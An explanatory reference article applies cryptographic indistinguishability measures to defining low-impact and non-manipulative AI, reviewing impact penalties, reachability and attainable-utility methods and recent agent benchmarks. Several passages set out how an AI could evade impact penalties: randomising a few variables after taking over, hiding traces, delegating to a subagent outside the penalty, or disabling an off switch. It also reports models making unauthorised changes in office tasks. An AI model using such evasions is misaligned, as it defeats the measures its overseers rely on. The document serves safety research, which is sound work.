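# Indistinguishability definitions from cryptography and privacy applied to low-impact and non-manipulative AI

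## What does it mean that two situations cannot be told apart?

A low-impact AI achieves its task while changing little else that matters. A non-manipulative AI informs or advises people without bypassing or subverting their reasoning. AI safety researchers want systems to have both properties but have no agreed definition of either. Cryptographers, privacy theorists and computer security researchers had similar trouble defining secrecy. They defined a system as safe if an observer cannot tell its behaviour from that of a harmless alternative. For example, an encryption scheme is secure if an eavesdropper who sees a scrambled message cannot tell which of two texts it hides.

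### Two goals without an agreed definition

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) motivates low impact with an ordinary goal, filtering spam in an email account. A weak AI would sort messages, but a very powerful one could also meet the goal by shutting down the internet. The usual remedy is a list of prohibitions, which has to grow with the AI's power because each new ability allows harms that the list omits. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose a general penalty on impact. The AI maximises U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily that impact is penalised. R is hard to define because every action, and every failure to act, rearranges particles throughout the future, so R has to pick out the changes that matter instead of counting them all.

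Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed attempts to define low impact formally and found that a definition was still "elusive". They illustrate the aim with a problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky: have an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Low-impact research is about the requirement to do nothing else. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the competing proposals back to 2016. Some penalise irreversible changes, some penalise a loss of the ability to reach desirable states, and others penalise any large change in the AI's ability to pursue goals it was not given.

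Far weaker systems already show the problem on a small scale. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) introduces the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless task but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorised. Most of these runs involved ambiguous requests. For example, if Alice has sent two emails with the same subject and the user asks the model to forward "the" email to a colleague, the benchmark counts it as a violation if the model forwards anything before asking which one the user meant. On unambiguous requests, the figure was 4.1%. The benchmark does not measure whether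 these changes harmed anyone.

Researchers dispute even the everyday meaning of manipulation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe it as influencing people towards some goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, but add that researchers disagree about how to separate the two. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, focus on how a manipulator deliberately circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason. Bengio and colleagues warn that rules against manipulation will probably also restrict useful influence, such as teaching and emotional support.

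### Four choices

Anyone who defines safety by comparison has to choose the two situations to compare, the view (the part of the world or of a conversation that the observer may see), the class of observers, and the tolerance (how large a difference the definition accepts). One situation contains the AI. In the other, called the baseline, the AI is absent or replaced by something harmless.

An experiment by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows how much depends on the first two choices, the baseline and the view. They recruited 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, who stated a belief about policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants then talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to advocate one side, while others turned over cards with fixed information. Afterwards everyone gave a final opinion. The cards were the baseline,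 and they also favoured one side, so the experiment measures the effect of a conversation relative to reading one-sided information. Neutral cards, or none, might have produced a different figure for the same model. The view contained the stated belief and two commitments, one in principle and one of money. It excluded later effects, such as a participant repeating the model's arguments to friends.

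The class of observers can range from a person who glances at the result to an ideal observer who knows all the probabilities and has unlimited time. For low impact, the choice of observer determines whether any action can count as low-impact. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which disturbs the air and later the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so that a different child is born and the world takes another course. An ideal observer who could trace such chains would find that every action has an enormous impact, while an observer who counts only predictable effects would not object to lifting a finger.

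The simplest tolerance is zero, but hardly anything that acts in the world can meet it. Any other tolerance needs a unit. Cryptographers use probability, while lawmakers have tended to use harm. For example, Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Definitions of this kind are harder to check than a list of prohibitions. *Knowledge and Security* (Pucella, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of property. An inspector can check that "the system never reaches a bad state" by examining one run at a time. Checking that "this observer never learns the secret" involves comparing runs, because what an observer can infer from one run depends on which other runs would have looked the same. The office benchmark tests the first kind of property, because a program judges each run by comparing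 the changes made with a list of permitted ones. If low impact means closeness to a baseline, a log of a single run can't establish it, because someone also has to know or estimate what would have happened otherwise and how often.

### Advantage and total variation distance

Let P be the probability distribution of what the observer sees when the AI is present, and Q the distribution under the baseline. The observer receives one sample and answers "AI" or "baseline". The observer's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

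advantage = | Pr(answer "AI" when the sample comes from P) − Pr(answer "AI" when it comes from Q) |

The advantage is 0 for an observer who ignores the sample and 1 for one who is always right. If the two situations are equally likely beforehand, an observer guesses correctly with probability ½ + ½ × advantage. The measure is widely used. For example, *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) applies it to algorithms that predict individual outcomes, to test whether an observer can tell real outcomes from ones drawn according to the predictions.

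Total variation distance is the advantage of the best possible observer, who answers "AI" whenever the sample is more probable under P than under Q. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For a finite set of outcomes, it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all of them. *Product testing with single-copy measurements* (2025) adds that this distance is a metric, so small distances along a chain can add up. If each of a hundred successive updates to an AI moves the world by 0.01 from where the previous version left it, the last world may be entirely different from the first.

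For example, if one coin is fair and another lands heads 51% of the time, the total variation distance between them is 0.01. An observer who sees one flip of a coin picked at random from the two does best by guessing "biased" on heads and "fair" on tails. That guess is right 50.5% of the time, which is practically no better than guessing without seeing the flip.

An observer can tell the coins apart more reliably with many flips. In 27,000 flips, a fair coin gives 13,500 heads on average and the biased coin 13,770. The count typically differs from its average by about 82, the standard deviation. The midpoint, 13,635, is about 1.645 standard deviations from each average, so an observer who guesses "biased" above it and "fair" below it has about a 5% chance of error with either coin. Statisticians call the number of samples needed for given error rates the sample complexity, which is the subject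 of *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024). A general formula in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude, about 23,000 before a constant factor that the formula leaves open. The number grows with the inverse square of the bias, so a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time would need about 108,000 flips.

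The same arithmetic applies to people. If a chatbot raises the chance that an undecided user picks one of two options from 50% to 51%, an observer who sees only that user's choice cannot detect the shift. It becomes detectable to an observer who sees the independent choices of a million such users, because it adds about 10,000 choices of that option, twenty times the standard deviation.

### KL divergence and test functions

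*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gives a standard bound: if the total variation distance is d for one sample, it is at most 1 − (1 − d)^k for k independent samples, which is at most k × d. The bound never understates the distance, but it is often very loose. Error rates of 5% each way require an advantage of 0.9, and for the coin the bound shows only that the observer needs at least 230 flips, when the true number is more than a hundred times larger.

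KL divergence does better here. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with the average taken under the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

One can read KL(P‖Q) as the average evidence for P over Q that each sample supplies when P is true. It adds up over independent samples. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is about 0.0002 per flip. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, so no observer can reach an advantage of 0.9 in fewer than about 8,100 flips. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ. KL(P‖Q) has no upper limit, and it is infinite if P allows an outcome that Q rules out.

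That last peculiarity matters for safety. Suppose an AI has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe that the baseline rules out, and otherwise changes nothing. KL(P‖Q) is infinite, while the total variation distance is only 0.001, a tenth of the distance between the two coins. This AI would therefore pass a test that allows a total variation distance of 0.01. Both values would be the same if the new event were harmless, such as a spam folder with an unfamiliar name, because neither measure accounts for how bad an event is.

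A third measure lets the person who writes the definition supply one. Choose a set F of test functions, each of which assigns a number to what the observer sees, and take the largest difference in expected value over the set:

distance over F = the maximum, for f in F, of | average of f under P − average of f under Q |

If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the result is total variation distance, which *A game of quantum advantage* (2020) similarly describes as a difference in expected values. A smaller set cannot give a larger distance, and it sometimes gives a misleadingly small one. Suppose a town uses exactly 100 units of electricity every day without the AI, and either 50 or 150 with equal probability when the AI is present. If the only test function is the amount used, the distance is zero. Adding a function that scores 1 when the town uses more than 120 units and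 0 otherwise raises the distance to 0.5. The total variation distance is 1, since a single day's reading shows whether the AI is present. Test functions can also give some outcomes more weight than others. A function that scores a catastrophe at a million and everything else at zero turns a one in a thousand risk into a distance of 1,000. This is an advantage over the other two measures, but whoever picks F has to say which changes matter, and low impact was attractive because nobody would have to spell that out in full.

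### Perfect, statistical and computational indistinguishability

How much safety indistinguishability provides depends on why the observer cannot tell two situations apart. The dining cryptographers puzzle, which Pucella retells, can illustrate all three cases. Alice, Betty and Charlene learn after dinner that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid their bill. They want to find out whether the agency paid, without revealing which of them paid if it did not. Each pair flips a coin that only those two can see. Each woman then announces whether the two coins she saw were different, but if she paid, she announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the three paid.

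Suppose Betty paid. Alice can work out that it was Betty or Charlene, and the only thing hidden from her is the coin those two flipped. If that coin is fair, everything Alice sees has exactly the same probability whichever of them paid. The two cases are then perfectly indistinguishable to her, meaning that the total variation distance between them is zero, and no amount of thought or computing would help her tell who paid.

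Now suppose the hidden coin lands heads 51% of the time. Swapping the payer affects the announcements in the same way as turning the hidden coin over, so Alice is in effect comparing 51% heads with 49% heads, a distance of 0.02. Statistical indistinguishability allows a distance above zero if it is so small that even an observer with unlimited computing power gains almost nothing. Cryptographers would reject 0.02. If the same friend paid every time, Alice could name her after about 6,800 dinners with a 5% chance of error. Cryptographers usually require that, as the secret key gets longer, the distance shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the key's length.

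For the last case, Betty and Charlene stop flipping coins and use a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a long string that looks random. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. The generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, so a truly random string is almost certainly not one of them. An observer with unlimited computing power could run through all the seeds, check whether any of them yields the string, and almost never be wrong. The total variation distance between the generator's output and true randomness is therefore very nearly 1, and the KL divergence is at least 999,872 bits. By both measures, the two distributions are about as far apart as they can be. But trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 seeds, at a billion billion per second, would take more than ten trillion years.

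Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no observer with realistic computing power can tell them apart appreciably better than by guessing. This relies on the assumption that no shortcut makes it feasible to search for the difference. Nobody has proved that secure pseudorandom generators exist, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. An observer with unlimited computing power might still tell the distributions apart, so an AI could cause an almost total change that no practical test would detect.

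Two distributions can be hard to tell apart even with enough data. *A game of quantum advantage* notes that a modest number of samples can be enough to separate them with the right test function, but that finding or evaluating this function may still take too long. Dwork and Tankala describe a more general limit. They model observers as circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates, and measure a circuit's size by its number of gates. For any function that answers yes or no to strings of bits, however complicated, and any limit on the observers' size, there is a randomised imitation whose answers on random inputs the observers cannot tell from the real ones. For a given tolerance, the imitation is larger than the observers only by a constant factor. They also give a new proof of a stronger statement, in which the imitation fools observers far larger than itself. At a tolerance of 0.1, and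 for a suitable size s that depends on the function, an imitation of size s can fool every observer of size up to s^100, so passing such a test is little evidence of the mechanism behind the answers.

### Three settings of the four choices

Differential privacy compares a computation's output on a set of records with its output after one record is changed. The observer sees the whole output and can have unlimited computing power, and the tolerance limits how much the change can alter the probability of any output. Simulation-based security compares what an observer sees in a real exchange with what a simulator produces without the secret. Usually the observer has realistic computing power and the tolerance is negligible. This idea underlies zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematical statements without revealing why they are true (Povšič, 2022, *Zero-Knowledge Authentication*). Noninterference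 compares a system's run with the same run after one party's actions are removed. The view is whatever another party can observe, and the basic form tolerates no difference in that view for any observer.

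## Can low impact be defined as leaving no detectable trace?

If someone lived in London in the 19th century and no record of them survives, they probably had little impact on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein use this example to support one of their definitions of low impact, which says an AI has low impact if nobody could later tell whether it had run. They propose four kinds of penalty R for the formula U = u − μR. All four compare the world where the AI runs with the world where it doesn't, but they differ in what the observer may see and how they measure the difference.

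### A switch that might fail

If an AI is certain to run, there is no case without it to compare with. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose sending the AI's start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts. ¬X is the event that the gas blocks the signal, and the world given ¬X is the baseline. X can be almost certain, as the designers would want, because a probability conditional on ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X is. The AI also sits in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is running, since their reactions would otherwise count as part of its impact.

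The task score u has an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without great difficulty, while R is supposed to grow without limit as impact grows. Otherwise the AI might accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous score.

### Billions of variables

A complete description of the world always shows whether the AI ran, because it includes the AI. In their first proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein therefore limit the observer to a list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list should have millions or billions of entries, so varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. It leaves out anything too closely tied to the AI, such as its electricity use.

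Two worlds belong to the same cell if every variable on the list has the same value in both. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any single cell:

R = max over cells c of | P(c | X) − P(c | ¬X) |

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. The definitions can also be rough. "The Shanghai stock exchange" could mean the signal on a particular wire, even in worlds that have no stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI in control of the world could set the variables to any values, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains that control.

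An example constructed for this reference shows a weakness in the formula. Suppose there are 10^9 cells, each equally likely without the AI. With the AI, the world always ends up in one of only 10^6 of those cells, again with equal probability, so the AI has ruled out 99.9% of the possible futures. The probability of each favoured cell rises from 10^−9 to 10^−6, and that of every other cell falls from 10^−9 to zero. The penalty is the largest of these changes, which is just under 10^−6. But the total variation distance is 0.999, so an observer who checks whether the world is in a favoured cell can almost always tell whether the AI was present.

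An AI could exploit this. It could take over the world, fix all the variables except 30, and set those 30 by flipping coins. No cell would then have a probability above 2^−30, about one in a billion, and the penalty could be no larger than that if the world without the AI is at least as unpredictable. Every extra variable that is hard to predict spreads the probability over more cells and so lowers the maximum penalty, although Armstrong and Levinstein expected extra variables to make the penalty harder to evade.

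They mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. Total variation distance is an obvious candidate, since it adds up the changes, but with so many variables it penalizes tiny changes too heavily. Take a billion independent yes-or-no variables with even odds, and suppose the AI shifts each of them by a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody would notice the shift in any one variable, yet the distance over all of them is above 0.99. An AI that nudges everything slightly would receive almost the same penalty as one that takes over. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why this is dangerous. If every available action already incurs the maximum penalty, the AI chooses as if there were no penalty.

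Naiff and Goel restate the proposal in terms of how far the variables move instead of how probable each cell is. Their example penalty is the expected size of the largest gap between any variable and its baseline. This would avoid the trick with the coins, but someone then has to decide how many points on the Shanghai index count as much as one unit of air pressure in Dhaka.

### What people would want to know

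The second proposal replaces the list of variables with a large set of utility functions, each of which scores whole futures. If the AI has low impact, learning that it ran should make little difference to the expected score under any of them. The comparison also has to hold after the observer learns other facts, S, drawn from a large collection F:

R = max over u′ and S of | E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X) |

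This is the distance over test functions from the previous section, with the utility functions as the tests, but it also conditions on the facts, which makes it considerably stricter. For example, an AI might seize control if a certain share price collapses, which happens in one future in a million, and otherwise do nothing. The average score over all futures would barely change, but the maximum includes the case where S contains the collapse, and the difference there is large.

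Armstrong and Levinstein want the set to represent more or less everything people may care about, and they suggest that the AI or another superintelligence could select it. The designers would add various other functions in case of gaps, and remove any that depend directly on whether the AI ran. So this version of low impact relies on a person or machine to work out what matters to people.

A measure of impact that ignores human values could treat a catastrophe as trivial. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment of Armstrong's in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the amount of mass displaced.

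### How many records give the AI away

The third proposal is the one that the forgotten Londoner illustrates. Take a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years after the switch, and let g stand for the events in it. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and access to the whole slice should assign g the same probability whether or not the AI ran. The AI can't compute these probabilities, so it estimates what the ideal reasoner would conclude. With b for background knowledge from before the switch and E′ for the AI's own expectation, the requirement is:

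R = E′ | P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b) | = 0

An ideal reasoner with all the data might always find some trace of the AI, so Armstrong and Levinstein also ask how much of the data it would need. They give it a random share ρ of the records in the slice and look for the smallest share at which the expected likelihood ratio exceeds 10. This ratio is the probability of the records if the AI ran divided by their probability if it did not, or the inverse. An AI that reshaped the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would reveal it.

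The published formula sets R equal to this smallest ρ. This gives the penalty the wrong sign, because a stealthier AI has a larger ρ and would receive a larger penalty. Using 1 − ρ instead corrects this.

Suppose the slice holds a million independent yes-or-no records with even odds, and the AI raises the chance of a yes to 51%. The expected ratio passes 10 after about 5,760 records, so ρ is about 0.6%. If the AI raises the chance only to 50.1%, it takes about 576,000 records, and ρ is about 58%. In both cases, an ideal observer who read that many records and then guessed whether the AI had changed the odds would still be wrong about 22% of the time, if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. The threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary, as Armstrong and Levinstein say.

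Averaging the ratio causes a more serious problem. Suppose one record in the slice is a log line that is certain to appear if the AI ran and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing otherwise. A random sample containing a share ρ of the data includes this line with probability ρ, and when it does, the ratio is a trillion. The average therefore passes 10 when ρ is only about one in a hundred billion, even if the AI changed nothing else. A single conspicuous trace can decide the result of a formula that was meant to measure how widely the traces are spread. Requiring the ratio to pass 10 in most samples, instead of on average, would avoid this. Neither version would prevent the AI from lowering its penalty by hiding what it did.

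### Comparing whole distributions

The last proposal compares general features of the two distributions over future worlds, such as their means, variances and peaks, instead of a chosen set of variables. The idea is that an unconstrained AI would push the future towards a few outcomes it favours, while without the AI the probability would be spread widely. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI might produce a distribution with similar statistics that is still concentrated on the worlds it prefers.

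KL divergence, the standard measure, fails because ¬X has probability 1 in the baseline and 0 once the AI has run. This makes KL(P given ¬X ‖ P given X) infinite for every AI, including one that does nothing. They suggest looking for a bounded measure. Total variation distance is bounded, but over complete worlds it equals 1 for every AI, for the same reason. Changing the measure does not help unless the view leaves out the switch and everything that reveals its position.

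### Making exceptions for useful work

Applied strictly, these penalties also forbid useful work, because anyone who receives a sensible answer from the AI knows that it ran. Arbital gives a worse example, in which an AI cures cancer and then keeps its measured impact down by killing enough people to hold the death rate steady. Armstrong and Levinstein describe several ways to allow a chosen effect.

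The simplest is to exempt one message, O. If the AI fails to start, a backup system sends a random message, so any O could also appear without the AI. The penalty then compares only worlds in which the same message went out:

R = max over cells c of | P(c | X, O) − P(c | ¬X, O) |

This penalty discourages the AI from using other routes, such as escaping from its box, but does not restrict the message, O. If O contains the plans for a weapon and people build it, they would also have built it after receiving the same plans by chance, so the weapon adds nothing to the penalty.

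Another method exempts a sign of success from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a stock is chosen at random if the AI is never turned on. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares worlds in which the AI's choice succeeded with worlds in which the random choice did, which happens one time in a thousand. The AI can therefore make success far more likely without penalty, but it has a reason to keep everything else as it would be after a successful random choice.

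The penalty in this case leaves out every world in which the announcement never comes, so if the AI's plan has a 1% chance of failing disastrously, the disaster isn't counted. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the method also needs successes that happen fairly often without the AI. If the announcement were that someone had cured all cancers within a year, it might be the result of a mistake or a hoax in nearly every world where it came without the AI. The AI would then have a reason to make the world look like one with a hoax.

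Their third method uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice computes the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Alice's utility function counts only worlds in which Bob is off, and Bob's counts only worlds in which Alice is off. The laser misses without both coordinates, so each AI can supply its own and still have a low impact in the worlds its utility function counts. Both AIs are actually almost certainly on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

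The penalty would still apply if Alice hid something dangerous in one coordinate, because it could do damage even with Bob off. But neither AI's penalty covers harm that arises only from the combination. Alice has no motive to cause such harm, but the penalty gives it no reason to prevent the harm either. The arrangement also breaks down if the AIs can observe their surroundings. A robot that must assume the other is off, and then sees it moving, has to explain the movement away, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect its behaviour to become undefined. They considered having each AI learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds it cares about and apply it to other worlds. But they found no easy way to rule out a concept such as "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts", which perfectly fits the worlds the AI learns from.

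Arbital describes how two AIs can also hide an impact that nobody meant to exempt. When each AI would take over the whole task if the other stopped, each calculates that its own work makes almost no difference, even though together they may make a very large one.

Arbital argues that exempting everything that follows from completing the task would allow too much. If the task is to paint all cars pink, the paint could consist of tiny machines that copy themselves, and their spread would follow from the painting just as people's surprise at the colour does. Ruling out the machines' spread but not the surprise seems to require the kind of judgment about bad consequences that low impact was meant to avoid.

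### Turning the penalty down

The designers could instead skip the exemptions and adjust μ, starting with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing and lowering it step by step until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might take it straight past the useful range into dangerous behaviour.

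Armstrong and Levinstein give no figures, but a simple example shows how lowering μ can move the AI straight from doing nothing to taking over. Suppose the AI picks whichever of three options has the highest total, u − μR. Doing nothing has u = 0 and R = 0. A modest plan has u = 0.9 and R = 0.95. Its penalty is high because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, news that the AI did anything at all could spread and affect economic policy or the future of AI research. Taking over has u = 1 and R = 1. When μ is above 1, doing nothing is best. As soon as μ falls below 1, taking over has the highest total. At μ = 0.97, its total is 0.03, while the modest plan's is about −0.02. The modest plan is never the best choice at any value of μ, because it offers less u per unit of penalty than taking over does.

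The danger is greatest when the penalty for a catastrophe is only slightly higher than the penalty for ordinary work. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted R to have no upper limit, but their penalty on cells is a difference between probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1 either. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when μ has become too low, since the AI may foresee long-term effects of its actions that people do not.

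### Reachable states and attainable goals

Later researchers turned to measures that they could test in simulations. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalised the loss of options. In their setting, a state is a complete description of a small simulated world. The reachability of state z from state x, written reach(x, z), is the largest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to z. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. If s is the current state and s′ the baseline state, relative reachability is the average loss over all n states of the world:

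d(s, s′) = (1/n) × Σ over z of max( reach(s′, z) − reach(s, z), 0 )

The sum distinguishes large losses from small ones. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested both measures in gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. Agents with relative reachability learned the longer route, while those with no penalty or the older measure took the shortest. In two other gridworlds, the results depended mainly on the choice of baseline.

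Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with attainable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much each of these values differs from its value after doing nothing (∅):

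penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

reward used = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

Here λ has the same role as μ. Suppose the agent could collect 10 under each of two auxiliary goals if it first did nothing, and breaking a vase would reduce one of these to 4. The penalty is then 6 out of 20, or 0.3. With λ = 0.67, the value used in the main tests, breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2, compared with the 1 it earns for completing the task.

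The reasoning is that designers often specify the wrong goal and correct it later, and an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one. The penalty also counts gains in ability, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that does so stays able to pursue nearly every goal, which it could not do after a shutdown.

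Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each with its own possible side effect, such as bumping into a person or disabling the off switch. They created the auxiliary goals by assigning random numbers to states. With a perfect model of the world, the agent achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. Relative reachability achieved it in three, and an ordinary learning agent in two. A version of the method that learned without a model failed only the off-switch test. In the gridworld with a box, as few as five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues attribute the method's advantage over relative reachability to its baseline and to penalising gains as well as losses. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it made the same choices.

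Lowering the penalty gradually worked in these simulations. With λ above 1 the agent never completed its task, and very small values brought side effects back, but values in between avoided both problems. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that designers can lower λ until the agent is effective. But the worlds were tiny and the side effects were known in advance, so the result provides little evidence about the sudden jump that worried Armstrong and Levinstein.

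Krakovna and colleagues showed that both measures belong to one family:

d(s, s′) = Σ over x of w_x × f( V_x(s′) − V_x(s) )

V_x assigns a value to each state, w_x is a weight, and f counts either losses only or all changes. In relative reachability, V_x is the reachability of a state, and in attainable utility preservation, it is the reward attainable under a goal. Each V_x can serve as a test function as defined in the previous section, although these measures add up the differences instead of taking the largest. They also compare what the agent could do next, which an observer may be unable to see.

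### A second agent outside the penalty

Because the penalty refers to the agent's own abilities, it has a loophole. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) works through this loophole in a gridworld. The agent earns its real reward when a robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the agent could get a robot to a red button, compared with how easily it could do so if it had just done nothing.

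The agent builds a second robot and programs it to wait two turns and then do whatever serves the blue-button goal. During construction, the agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so it incurs no penalty. Afterwards the agent does nothing, which is identical to the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

Some versions of the penalty simulate several future turns under a fixed policy before comparing, but this does not necessarily help. The agent can program the second robot to preserve the agent's abilities as long as the agent follows that policy, and to act freely once the agent does anything else. The simulation then shows no change in the agent's abilities, even though the second robot is soon free in reality.

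If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the second robot remains under some restrictions. For example, it may move close enough to press the red button, which the agent could not do without a penalty, but it must not press it. Armstrong also found that with this baseline a penalty on losing abilities still works, while a penalty on gaining them mostly fails. An agent may not need a second robot, because it can limit its own future actions to keep its measured power low while it does what it wanted to do.

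Naiff and Goel call measures of this kind indexical because they refer to a particular agent. They point out that persuading a human to do the work could have the same effect as building a robot. The comparison over billions of variables is not indexical. If the Shanghai stock exchange closes at a different level, the penalty is the same whether the AI, a robot it built or a person it persuaded caused the change.

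### From gridworlds to language models

Measuring relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues found impractical beyond gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that these measures require fully observable states, while advanced agents work in open-ended environments that cannot be fully observed.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids both problems by replacing the attainable rewards with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The method also adjusts the weight λ while the agent is running. After each step it adds η × (loss − α) to λ, where the loss measures the harm just done, α is the harm rate that the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment.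 If the baseline action is always harmless and the evaluators always score other actions differently from it, the average loss after t steps is at most

α + ( (λ* − λ₀) / η + 1 ) / t

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is the weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline.

The main test on a sequence of connected decisions used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations.

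| Setting in *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With the 15% target, the agent had far fewer violations than the unrestricted one and earned about the same reward. The method also kept the rate of unsafe outcomes near the target in a separate test on software tasks. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. For the 5% target, the step size and the weights the method reached in the game imply a bound of at least 13% after 100 steps.

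This replaces the gradual lowering of μ with automatic feedback, but λ rises only after something has gone wrong. The method suits frequent, minor harms. *Calibrating Conservatism* acknowledges that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, which were the main reason for low-impact AI.

Other recent work on language-model agents uses permissions instead of a distance between worlds. The office benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, for example, uses a list of authorised changes. Violation rates ranged from 5.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. They were about 22% when the target belonged to a larger structure, such as a recurring series of meetings, and 9% when it stood largely alone. Such lists are feasible for 201 prepared tasks, but someone has to write one for each task.

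Some practical tools also address irreversible actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a guard that blocks an agent's hard-to-reverse actions. It also describes labels in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. These labels mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but they are only advisory. Arbital had suggested a similarly modest use for impact measures, which was to show operators a plan's largest effects and let them decide.

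## Which world should the AI's world be compared with?

The definitions of secure encryption and noninterference specify both situations that an observer must fail to tell apart. When an AI acts in the real world, only one of the two situations happens. The designers have to choose the other and estimate what it would have been like. If they choose poorly, a penalty on impact can cause harm.

### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

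Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in their gridworlds. Let s_t be the state of the world after t steps, and s_0 the state in which the agent starts. Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. The baseline state b_t can then be:

starting state: b_t = s_0

inaction: b_t = N(N(…N(s_0))), applying N t times

stepwise inaction: b_t = N(s_{t−1})

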